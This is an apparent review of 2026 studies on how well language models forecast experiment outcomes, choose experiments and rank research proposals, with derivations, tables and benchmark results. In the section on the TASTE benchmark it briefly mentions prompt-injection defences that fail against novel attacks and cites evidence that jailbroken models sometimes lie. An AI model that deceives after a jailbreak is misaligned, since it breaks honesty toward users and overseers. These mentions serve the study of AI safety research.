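Models can also learn to predict results from the records of past experiments instead of published papers. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained on the outcomes of past programs for MLE-bench tasks. Its predictions about new programs were more accurate than those of much larger models that were only prompted. Some of this accuracy comes from familiarity with the task, because knowing the usual range of scores is enough to predict many results. Failures are harder to predict because changing one line can cause a different error, and looking up a similar program's record rarely gave the right cause. The model was worst at predicting which programs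 would run out of time. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) applies the same approach to the training runs of language models.

Retraining the model may not be necessary. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running language models. The experiments had used over 171,000 hours of computing time on H100 chips. They found that giving a model relevant research knowledge can improve its ranking of proposed changes more than switching to another model or making it think longer. If so, an AI company's own logs are a considerable advantage, because they include the failures that published papers leave out.

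Wen and colleagues' results for models without such help are also out of date. The five models that Bansal and colleagues tested in October 2026 correctly predicted the direction of most results without fine-tuning or records of past experiments. But these models saw the code and the current score, and half of the ideas they judged were designed to fail, so the two tests don't show how much of the improvement is due to better models.

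### Knowing when a forecast can be trusted

An accurate forecast is more useful if the forecaster can tell how far to trust it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the natural sciences with 405 questions from papers published after 31 March 2025. Half the questions are about biology, a quarter about physics and a quarter about chemistry. Specialists described each experiment's set-up and what was measured, then asked for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a written answer or a number within an acceptable range.

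The 15 models, which had no web access, answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. A separate group of experts, working in their own subfields, got about 20%. These scores are not directly comparable with the much higher ones for AI research, because guessing would get less than 50% on most of these questions. Multiple-choice questions were the easiest and numerical ones the hardest. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the multiple-choice questions without the options, accuracy fell, so the models had got some of them right by recognising a plausible answer. Chemistry was the hardest subject on average, and experts got only 9% of its questions right.

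People and models differed most clearly in how well they judged which outcomes they could predict. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no better a guide. The experts averaged 20% overall, so at most about a fifth of the questions can be in the group they got 80% right, but even a small set of dependable forecasts is valuable if one knows which they are.

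The models did better on the questions that the experts had rated as feasible, so some outcomes were more predictable for the models too, but they couldn't identify which ones. They also couldn't reliably supply the background they needed. Notes prepared by specialists raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, while notes that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it.

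The models in SciPredict date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at judging when their own forecasts are reliable. Bansal and colleagues' study doesn't test this, because they asked for a single predicted score with no statement of confidence. An agent with limited computing time can save some of it by skipping experiments whose results it can already predict. But if it can't tell which of its predictions are reliable, it may skip an experiment that would have proved it wrong.

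## Does better prediction lead to better choices of what to run?

An agent can forecast results well and still choose badly. It may pick experiments that are so likely to succeed that it learns little from running them. It may also be right about most candidates but wrong about the two or three best ones, which are the only ones it has the resources to run.

### Chance of success and value of information

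Suppose the agent from the opening example has to settle the plan for a long training run. It intends to remove near-duplicate texts and keep its current schedule for the learning steps, and it is considering two experiments. The first repeats an earlier test in which removing duplicates helped. It takes 4 hours of computing time, and the agent is 90% sure it will get the same result. If it doesn't, the agent will leave the duplicates in, which would save 30 hours on average. The second experiment tries a new schedule for the learning steps. It takes 20 hours, and there is a 30% chance that the results will be good enough for the agent to adopt the new schedule, which would save 150 hours on average.

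An experiment's value is how much better the agent expects to do with the result than without it, minus the cost. If $a$ is the agent's plan, $x$ the result, $U$ the payoff and $c$ the cost, then

$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a, x)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a) - c$$

When a result leaves the plan unchanged, the agent does exactly what it would have done without the experiment and gains nothing. Only results that change the plan count, so the formula reduces to

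$$V = qG - c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the result changes the plan and $G$ is the average gain when it does.

| | Repeat the duplicates test | Try the new schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of changing the plan ($q$) | 10% | 30% |
| Average gain if the plan changes ($G$) | 30 hours | 150 hours |
| Cost ($c$) | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| Value ($qG - c$) | −1 hour | 25 hours |

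An agent that ranked the two by their chance of success would pick the one that loses an hour. The new schedule would be worth trying even with only a 14% chance of success.

Repeating a test is sometimes worthwhile. If the first result was noisy and the agent is only 70% sure of it, the same repeat is worth $0.3 \times 30 - 4 = 5$ hours. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested how well models judge when to repeat, using a simulated laboratory campaign in which measurements are noisy and the agent has to divide a fixed budget between new candidates and repeats of promising ones. Three models used most of the budget on repeats. In one simulated setting, one model had the opposite fault and trusted single readings. Every model's final pick in that setting was worse than that of a basic scripted strategy. The models that repeated too much seem to have run out of ideas, because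 they repeated less when given a list of untried candidates.

When the budget is fixed, the agent should also compare what each experiment returns per hour. The repeat returns 3 hours for 4 spent (0.75 per hour), and the new schedule returns 45 for 20 (2.25 per hour). *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) proposes a similar ratio, information per unit of cost, for instructions that leave some choices to whoever carries them out. For example, an instruction to test whether removing duplicates helps could mean a test on all of the data or on a tenth of it, which differ in cost and value. The method scores several designs that fit the instruction. Its scores agreed to some extent with the judgments of six models and 18 people.

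Often nobody can estimate an experiment's payoff in hours, so the usual substitute is how much uncertainty it should remove. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested ten models on simulated chemical reactions, each with 20 possible mechanisms and five rounds of experiments to find the right one. It compared them with a program that simulates each possible experiment under every mechanism and runs the one expected to leave the least uncertainty. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified more mechanisms than a standard statistical search but fewer than this program. Weaker models could often say which mechanisms were still plausible and how they differed, but had more trouble designing an experiment to distinguish them. Human experts' ratings support this last finding less consistently than ratings by models do.

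### What a forecast is worth when picking the best of many

Much machine-learning research is a search for the change that gives the best score. Running a candidate change also produces the improved program, so the agent mostly wants to find the candidate with the largest gain. Bansal and colleagues give a rule for how much a forecast helps. Under a simple Gaussian model, the candidate with the highest forecast yields, on average, $\sqrt{R^2}$ times the best candidate's gain.

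The rule takes a few lines to derive. Let $g_i$ be the gain of candidate $i$ relative to the average candidate, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the gains. Let $z_i$ be the forecast for candidate $i$, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $r$ be its correlation with the gain, so that $r = \sqrt{R^2}$. If forecasts and gains are jointly Gaussian, meaning that both follow bell curves and the relation between them is a straight line plus random scatter, then

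$$g_i = \sigma\left(r z_i + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, e_i\right)$$

where $e_i$ is the part of the result that the forecast misses. It averages zero and doesn't depend on $z_i$. The agent picks the candidate with the largest $z_i$. It can't see $e_i$, so the $e_i$ of the candidate it picks still averages zero. If $m_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ independent draws from a standard bell curve, then

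$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain of the top-ranked candidate}] = \sigma r m_n$$

An agent that could see the actual gains would pick the best candidate, whose expected gain is $\sigma m_n$. The expected gain from choosing by forecast is $r$ times this, whatever the number of candidates. The scale of the forecasts doesn't matter, because doubling them all would leave the same candidate ranked first.

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an R² of 0.49 in Bansal and colleagues' test, which corresponds to $r = 0.7$. With ten candidates, $m_{10}$ is about 1.54, so at this accuracy the top-ranked candidate gains $0.7 \times 1.54 = 1.08\sigma$ on average, compared with 1.54σ for the best candidate and zero for a random one. Running only the top-ranked candidate is therefore slightly better than running four at random and keeping the best, which gains 1.03σ on average.

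Real candidates can differ greatly from these assumptions. Suppose that five of ten candidates lower the score by 2 points, four do nothing and one raises it by 2. A forecaster knows which five are harmful but can't tell the others apart, so it predicts −2 for each harmful candidate and +0.4, the average of the rest, for each of the others. Its R² is 0.82, so by the rule, the agent should get 90% of the best candidate's gain. But the agent has to pick at random among the five harmless candidates, so its pick scores 0.4 on average. That is 1.2 points above the average of all ten candidates, which is −0.8, and only 43% of the best candidate's gain of 2.8 points. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of their ideas to be harmful, so some of the R² they found probably comes from telling harmful ideas from the rest.

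The rule also measures gains relative to the average candidate, which may well lower the score itself. If the average candidate lowers the score by 1σ, the top-ranked of ten raises it by only 0.08σ, while the best raises it by 0.54σ. An agent also usually chooses among ideas for a single task, so the relevant R² is the one for that task. For Opus 5.5, the rule gives 97% on classifying toxic comments and 62% on dog breeds.

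### Choosing three experiments out of sixteen

Testing choices directly avoids these assumptions. Wang and colleagues, who used records of earlier experiments to improve a model's predictions, also checked whether those predictions led to better selections. They divided experiments with known results into pools of 16 and had the model pick three from each pool, repeating this for 200 random divisions. They then measured regret, the gain the model loses by missing the best candidate in the pool.

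Better prediction led to better choices on average, but not in every setting. Records from the same research setting, such as one model's training program, cut regret by an average of 58% across five settings and raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other settings cut average regret by 52% across five settings in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. In a setting called Marin, records from elsewhere raised the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.50 but did not consistently improve the choice of three.

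Past records can also mislead. In one setting, the standard program already used a training method called Muon. A simple statistical method, which averages the results of similar experiments elsewhere, predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the score by 0.018. It did so because such changes had mostly helped in programs that started without Muon. The variant actually made the score worse by 0.036. A language model given no records predicted that the score would get worse by 0.035.

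Wang and colleagues then let an agent make 24 selections over several rounds. Its best result was 15.8% better with records from the same setting than without records, and 11.6% better with records from other settings. These gains are much smaller than the cuts in regret, probably because an agent with 24 tries finds some good candidates even if it chooses poorly.

### A tournament among fifteen candidates

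The choices in Wang and colleagues' study came from a list of experiments that somebody had already run. An agent working on a new problem has to choose among programs it has just written, and each choice affects what it can try next. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Research Preference Models*, using an agent that searches for good machine-learning programs. The agent had 24 hours on one H200 chip for each of 20 tasks involving text or tables, and Foster and colleagues repeated every task ten times.

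The agent normally takes its best program so far, writes one modified version and runs it. Foster and colleagues had it write 15 versions instead. A language model then compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. For each comparison, the model read both plans, both programs and the scores of earlier programs, then picked a winner. It wasn't asked to predict scores because early trials had shown that language models do this unreliably. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and judged the programs, so the judge had no advantage in general ability over the writer.

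In a second version, an agent could run small pilot experiments before each choice. It had about five minutes on the chip, which counted towards the 24 hours. A typical pilot trained both programs on part of the data or for fewer passes.

On a scale where 0 is the worst result of any agent and 1 is the best published result, random choice scored 0.684 on average, the tournament 0.711, and the version with pilots 0.729. Foster and colleagues also tested an oracle that ran all 15 candidates at every step and kept the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra runs towards the time limit. It scored 0.748, so the tournament achieved about 42% of the oracle's gain over random choice, and the version with pilots achieved about 70%. An oracle that used the hidden test scores reached 0.759.

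Better choices saved more time than you might expect from these differences. The unguided agent took 24 hours to reach its final score. The tournament reached the same score after 14.9 hours, and the version with pilots reached it after 15.5 hours. The pilots slowed the agent down at first, and their advantage appeared only late in the run. These times leave out the judge's computation, which took about 40 minutes per 24-hour run. Counting it lowers the tournament's final score slightly, to 0.708.

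The evidence that the gains are real is fairly weak. A random run with either version beat a random unguided run on the same task about 59% of the time, but the 95% intervals start at 50.7% for the tournament and 50.2% for the version with pilots, just above the 50% expected if guidance made no difference. This comparison gives no reason to prefer one version to the other. Foster and colleagues also found evidence that the choices themselves made the difference. They measured how far each chosen candidate scored above the average of its group of 15, and runs with better choices ended with higher scores (a correlation of 0.55).

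They also tested the judge on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier searches, leaving out near-ties. GPT-5 picked the more promising program in 65% of pairs by reading the programs, and in 79% after five minutes of pilot experiments. Half an hour of pilots raised this to 83%, and four hours to only 84%. Small differences in pairwise accuracy matter a lot in a knockout, because the best of 15 candidates usually has to win four rounds. If every comparison had the average accuracy, the best candidate would win all its rounds about 18% of the time at 65% accuracy and 38% of the time at 79%. Picking at random would find it 7% of the time. These figures are rough because the best candidate should be easier than average to recognise, and GPT-5 was not the judge in the full runs.

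The judge's accuracy was 68% when its reasoning referred to earlier results from the search and 62% when it didn't. Accuracy was slightly lower when the judge made arguments about a program's architecture. Pilots were less reliable when they used only part of the data. Removing a program's learning-rate schedule to save time made the comparison much worse, presumably because some programs were good partly because of their schedules. The pilot agent tended to stop early, so Foster and colleagues told it that it had 45 minutes when it had five.

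These results come from one agent design, one model and one set of tasks. Even an oracle that ran every candidate and kept the best would have improved the final score by only 0.064, so a much larger improvement would require better candidates or a better way of searching.

### Choosing which training runs to continue

An agent can also start several runs, watch them for a while and stop the ones that look unpromising. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* tests the forecasts this decision relies on, using 682 real training runs. A model receives the first 20% of a run's learning curve, the run's settings and a description, and predicts the rest of the curve.

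To see what such forecasts are worth, the study replayed old sweeps, which are sets of runs that differ in a few settings such as model size or learning rate. Every run in a sweep of $n$ gets 20% of its budget, and the $m$ runs with the best forecasts continue to the end. The total cost, as a share of the cost of finishing every run, is

$$0.2 + 0.8\,\frac{m}{n}$$

Continuing one run out of ten therefore uses 28% of the full budget, and continuing five uses 60%. The obvious alternative to a forecast is to continue whichever runs are ahead at the 20% mark.

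In pretraining sweeps, continuing the one run picked using GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts gave a final result that fell short of the sweep's best by, on average, no more than 1% of the gap between its best and worst runs. Doing as well by continuing the current leaders would require continuing a quarter of the runs in the six sweeps from the Marin project and half of the runs in the four sweeps from DCLM. The forecasts reduced the total training budget by 33.5% on Marin and 42.6% on DCLM. These are estimates in hindsight from ten sweeps, and no forecaster beat the method of following the current leaders by a statistically significant margin in any group of sweeps.

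The forecasts did not improve choices in sweeps of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training on rewards). The run leading at 20% often finished best, so the forecasts could not improve on choosing it. In the ten Marin fine-tuning sweeps, continuing the leader always found the best run, while continuing GPT-5.6 Sol's first choice lost about 3% of the range. In three other reinforcement-learning sweeps, the leader often did not finish best, but the forecasts were no better at picking the run that did.

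A more accurate forecaster can make worse choices. On the Marin pretraining sweeps, Claude Opus 5 removed 80% of the error that comes from assuming the curve stays flat, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed 75%. But when only one run could continue, Claude Opus 5's choice fell short of the best by 19% of the range, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 1%. This can happen because some errors reduce accuracy without changing the order of the runs. If a forecaster puts every run in a sweep 0.1 too low, the order stays the same, but much smaller errors that differ from run to run can swap the top two. In a simulation where errors differed from run to run, a forecaster had to remove about 95% of the flat-curve error before it could safely continue only one run.

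Asking a model to choose the better run may work better than asking it to predict numbers. The study includes 72 new training runs of a small model, in half of which a change to the code stopped part of the model from learning after step 150. The forecasters saw only the first 100 of 500 steps, before the change took effect. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each picked the better run in all 36 pairs that differed only in whether the change was present. The run that was ahead at step 100 turned out better in 46% of these pairs. But the change always did harm, so a forecaster that always picked the unchanged run would also have got all 36 right. A second set of 72 runs therefore included a change that helped. GPT-5.6 Sol again got 36 out of 36, and Claude Opus 5 got 35.

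In the first set, when asked directly to compare runs, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 72% accuracy on the pairs whose differences appeared only after the forecast. Ranking the same kinds of pairs by its numerical forecasts gave 54%. In 51 cases from the old sweeps where the leader was already the best run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly abandoned it four times when asked to compare runs, while following its numerical forecasts would have meant abandoning it 20 times. Even so, the direct comparisons weren't significantly better than always keeping the leader.

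### How agents rank their own experiments

The studies so far have a score to improve, so the best candidate is the one with the highest score. When agents choose their own questions, somebody has to judge what each result was worth. In the rTaste study, Kanke judged the results of 415 small experiments. Six models each read seven recent papers and proposed five experiments per paper as a single researcher, then five as a team of several copies. One attempt produced nothing, which left 83 sets of five.

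For every experiment, the agent set a threshold that the result should pass. It then stated the probability of passing and ranked the five by how much they deserved to be pursued. A separate coding agent attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, with at most 45 minutes on one chip for each attempt, and 412 of them produced a result. This is expensive but valuable, because most tests never find out what the rejected experiments would have shown. (A company that can't afford to run everything could run a random sample of what its agents reject.)

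Three models then checked whether each experiment followed its plan and whether its evidence was valid, rated its research value from 0 to 3, and ranked each set of five. Two of these models had already searched the literature for earlier versions of each idea. By these standards, 194 of the 415 experiments were sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of.

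The agents had some ability to forecast. Their Brier score was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always stating the pass rate observed on the other six papers. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans did about as well. The agents' score was better by 0.006 (95% interval −0.009 to 0.021), so reading related papers and the original code didn't measurably improve their forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a better score than the agents', 0.179.

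Some agents set stricter thresholds and passed less often, so the last column of the table below gives the score each agent would have got by stating its own overall pass rate every time.

| Agent | Pass rate | Brier score | Score from always stating the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |
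| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |

Claude Opus 5.5 beat a constant forecast of its own pass rate by slightly more than GPT-6 Astra did, although Astra's score looks much better. GPT-6 Luna would have scored better by giving the same probability every time, but the right probability could be known only after the results were in.

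The agents' rankings were less impressive than their forecasts. The experiment an agent ranked first was the auditors' favourite in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But that was only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment the agent had written down first (95% interval −8 to 15), so Kanke couldn't show that ranking the experiments improved on the order in which the agent wrote them down. The two were the same experiment in 47% of the sets. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

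Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first. To identify the obvious ones, Kanke asked each of the six models to list ten follow-ups after reading only the paper. The first experiment in a set was on one of these lists 61% of the time, and the fifth was on one 35% of the time. For one paper about a method for faster text generation, the four larger models all began with the same check of an argument in the paper's appendix, both alone and as teams.

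First choices also passed more often, meeting their threshold in 47% of the sets, against 29% for last choices. This looks like the mistake in the example of the two experiments, where the likelier success was worth less, but the averages alone don't prove it. An experiment with a 47% chance of passing is more uncertain than one with a 29% chance, and uncertain results are often the most informative. However, a mixture of near-certain successes and near-certain failures could also average 47%. To tell whether the first choices were mistakes, one would need to know how much each result could change the next decision.

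Whether an experiment passes also depends on where the agent sets the threshold. In four sets, agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. Three of the experiments passed because their agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed because its agent had set it at 8.

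The agents knew that every experiment would run, so their rankings had no consequences. They might think harder if the rankings decided which experiments to run. Kanke suggests a follow-up in which agents divide a fixed budget among their own experiments and revise the plan after seeing the first results.

Models produced all the labels in the study. The auditors found eight of ten faults that Kanke had another model insert, and raised no false alarms on the ten originals. They agreed moderately well with each other about research value but poorly about whether an experiment had followed its plan. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models being tested, and all three saw the results before judging what an experiment was worth. Like the agents, they tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher. Some of the agreement between the agents' first choices and the auditors' favourites may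 therefore come from a preference that language models share, and Kanke had no human ratings to check this against.

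## Do models rank proposals as experienced researchers do, and is that the right standard?

Kanke's study used only models as judges, but Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared models with people in *TASTE*. They showed each model two proposals for AI safety research and checked whether it picked the one that an experienced safety researcher preferred. The best of 19 models matched the researcher's choice in 60% of the pairs. Other researchers matched it in an estimated 77%, but only after Baig and colleagues had discarded most of the judgments they collected. Before that, the researchers agreed with one another about as often as expected by chance.

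### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 what question might have motivated each one, discarded the poor questions, added some of their own and kept 45. One example involves prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model will read. The question is what research would help a team whose defences keep scoring well on its benchmarks, while new attacks "that look nothing like the test set" get through in real use. One proposal might add more attacks to the benchmark, and another might study why defences that pass it fail elsewhere. Choosing between them requires judging which would teach the team more.

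Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question. Several rounds of automated selection cut these to three per question, or 135 in all, favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Each describes a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach in about 250 words.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals, four to each question. They first worked alone, giving each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Each proposal took about ten minutes, six alone and four in discussion.

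Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion.

| Judgments | Comparisons, without ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 328 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 285 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 70 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 58 | 68% |
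| Same, scores at least 2 points apart, one question | 18 | 83% |
| Same, scores at least 2 points apart, different questions | 135 | 79% |
| Final set of pairs | 85 | 77% |

Baig and colleagues credit the rise from 53% to 68% to discussion and confidence together. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. It may have helped where researchers were confident, since agreement there rose from 59% to 68%, but with so few comparisons that is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, which is some evidence that talking adds more than pooling opinions, though the sample is just as small.

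Very few pairs of proposals for the same question met the requirements of strong confidence and a two-point gap, so Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions. They could do this because every proposal had an overall score on the same scale. This gave 166 pairs, but four proposals appeared in between 21 and 40 pairs each. Limiting each proposal to ten pairs left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Only 18 of these pairs compare proposals for the same question.

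### Where the 77% comes from

For the other 74 pairs, often no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew one outside researcher at random for each proposal and compared the two scores. Suppose the researcher who supplied the label preferred proposal A to B. The two outside researchers who scored A gave it 4 and 2, and the two who scored B gave it 3 and 1. Three of the four possible draws put A ahead (4 against 3, 4 against 1 and 2 against 1) and one puts B ahead (2 against 3), so agreement on this pair is 75%. Ties don't count, which removed seven pairs from the estimate.

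The 77% estimate depends on some arbitrary choices. When Baig and colleagues varied which pairs they removed to enforce the limit of ten, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement. They think 77% is slightly too low, because researchers use the five-point scale differently and the random draws mix their scores. But they justified their filters by the agreement these produced in the same data, which tends to make an estimate too high. They also left out scores for 24 more questions, written from published papers, because agreement there was much lower.

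The labels also come from very few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 and another 27. On 16 pairs, most of the outside researchers' scores favoured the proposal that counts as the wrong answer. A model that had perfectly learned the general view among safety researchers would be marked wrong on those pairs.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The most common cause, at 23%, was that the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. In 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Both found the text confusing in 6%, and in 5% it was unclear how far a proposal had to answer its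 question. Other causes made up the remaining 19%.

For example, one pair disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) have side effects that could help detect them. One researcher liked it as a simple first step. Her partner thought it merely did what the question asked and preferred a different proposal, citing evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings.

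More time would probably resolve the disagreements caused by misreadings, confusing texts and gaps in reading, which make up about a third of the total. Experiments could settle many of the disputes about facts. Neither would settle how much novelty is worth compared with tractability, so even very careful researchers would probably not agree on every pair.

### How the models did

For each pair of proposals, each model gave the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first one higher. The model had the researchers' scoring instructions and answered four times, seeing the proposals in both orders, each with and without the motivating questions. Baig and colleagues averaged the four probabilities and counted the favoured proposal as the model's choice.

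Fable 5 scored 60%, Kimi K3 59% and Grok 4.5 58%. Most of the others scored near 50%, including Claude Opus 5 (51%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48%). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. The newest of these models came out in July 2026, so the results don't cover Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which did well at forecasting experiments.

More reasoning helped Fable 5, which went from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It improved by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when it scored each proposal in a pair separately. No other model improved in both formats. Adding examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments to the instructions raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. Models given examples often relied on crude rules based on, for example, which techniques a certain researcher seemed to like.

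Some models' answers also depended on the order of the two proposals. Swapping them changed one model's probabilities by 25 percentage points on average. Part of that change is inconsistency, because asking the model again in the same order changed its answers by 16 points. Fable 5's answers changed by about 4 points in both cases. Models that changed more after a swap tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.46), even though the scoring averages over both orders.

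Most models also did worse when they could see the motivating question. The instructions told both researchers and models to judge the proposals themselves, not how well they answered the question. But when two proposals shared a question, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on how well a proposal answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. On the 18 shared-question pairs, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. Hiding the question helped 16 of the 19 models. A research agent usually works from a question that somebody has set, so it may well also favour the most direct answer over the most useful project.

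Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall choices closely followed their importance judgments, but those judgments barely predicted the researchers' preferences. The models' novelty judgments predicted the researchers' preferences better (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no connection with the models' overall choices. The novelty judgments apparently contained some information about the researchers' taste that the overall choices didn't reflect.

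### What 92 pairs can show

For a model that guesses on every pair, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.052$$

A guesser will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5's result corresponds to 55 correct pairs, and a guesser would do at least that well about one time in 26. That would be fairly good evidence of skill if Fable 5 were the only model tested, but it was the best of 19. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would get at least 55 pairs right about half the time. The models' answers aren't independent, so the true chance is lower, but the overall score alone doesn't establish that any of them can do the task. Narrowing the guesser's range from 10 points either side of 50% to 5 would take about 380 independent pairs.

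Fable 5's result on the 74 pairs with different questions is stronger. It scored 69% when it could see the questions, more than three standard errors above chance. But it scored 61% without seeing them, and selecting the best model's best subset exaggerates its skill.

The ranking of the models means little because it depends on how the question is asked. When models were asked for their own judgment instead of a prediction about a named researcher, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, which would have put it first in the main results, while Grok 4.5's fell from 58% to 50%.

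The evidence for a gap between models and researchers is stronger. Fable 5 is 17 points behind the researchers, give or take about 13, and a model at 50% is further behind than chance can easily explain. But these margins are calculated as if the pairs were independent, and the same proposals recur across pairs. Removing the four most frequent proposals leaves 52 pairs. Researchers agreed with about 70% of the labels on those pairs and Fable 5 with 62%, a difference well within the margin of error.

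The comparison may also be unfair. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader pointed out that the researchers had talked their judgments over and the models had not. Since individual researchers barely agreed before discussion, the result doesn't show that a model is worse than a researcher working alone. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a reasoning model can use its thinking time instead of a discussion, but accepted that "models perform worse than pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage" might be a fairer conclusion. Another reader thought that the researchers had too little time, at ten minutes per proposal, and that the models had too little information, since they couldn't search the web.

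### When the experts' votes are noisy

In a much larger study, sampling error is less of a problem, but disagreement is more of one. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected over 6,000 votes from 105 computer scientists. For each comparison, two AI systems received the titles and abstracts of a real paper's references, and each proposed a new method. A researcher in the field, who didn't know which systems had written the proposals, then voted on which was better overall and on four narrower qualities, such as novelty and feasibility.

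When two or more researchers voted on the same pair, they agreed 56.8% of the time on overall quality and 53.8% on feasibility. Chen and colleagues then asked 14 language models to predict the votes, and the models matched 59.5% to 72.6% of them on overall quality and 55% to 65% on feasibility. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can't yet stand in for experts and have particular trouble spotting ideas that sound plausible but wouldn't work.

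The low agreement among the experts weakens that conclusion. Suppose each expert independently picks the proposal that most experts would prefer with probability $q$. Two experts then agree with probability

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

A judge that always chose the majority view would match a single expert's vote with probability $q$. For $A = 0.568$ this is 68%, and it is lower if some pairs are harder than others. Most of the models scored in the low to middle 60s, close to this limit. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 72.6% is above it, so the two percentages probably differ in how they handle ties or in which pairs they cover. For feasibility the limit is about 64%, so the models' lower scores there may be due more to disagreement among the experts than to the models' judgment.

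The same formula shows that a model could score above 77% on *TASTE*. If all the researchers were equally reliable, a model that always chose the majority view could score about 87%.

Noisy votes can still produce a reliable ranking of systems. When Chen and colleagues recomputed their ranking 200 times, using a random half of the voters each time, it hardly changed (an average rank correlation of 0.98). Random disagreement cancels out over thousands of votes, but a bias shared by most voters does not. Between systems of similar strength, the researchers preferred the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons, and their overall votes correlated especially closely with how specific a proposal was. The top systems wrote full plans with formulas and step-by-step methods. Voters judging only the text can't tell whether a detailed plan is better research or just looks more finished.

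### A bias towards approval

An agent with fifteen candidate experiments has to decide whether each is good enough to run, which isn't necessary when choosing the better of two proposals. Models' errors on this task fall more heavily in one direction. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a planned experiment can test its hypothesis. A plan could fail, for instance, because it compares a method only with weak baselines or because its measure doesn't match its claim.

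Ho and colleagues had a language model extract the hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results, from 1,099 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used the conference reviewers' average soundness score to determine the correct answer for each proposal. They kept only papers on which the reviewers roughly agreed and left out those with middling scores, which gave 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

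Under an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved an average of 74% of the unsound proposals and 92% of the sound ones. Under a stricter prompt to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 20% of the unsound proposals and 36% of the sound ones. Accuracy averaged across the two groups was 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one. The strict prompt made the models approve fewer proposals of both kinds, but it didn't make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

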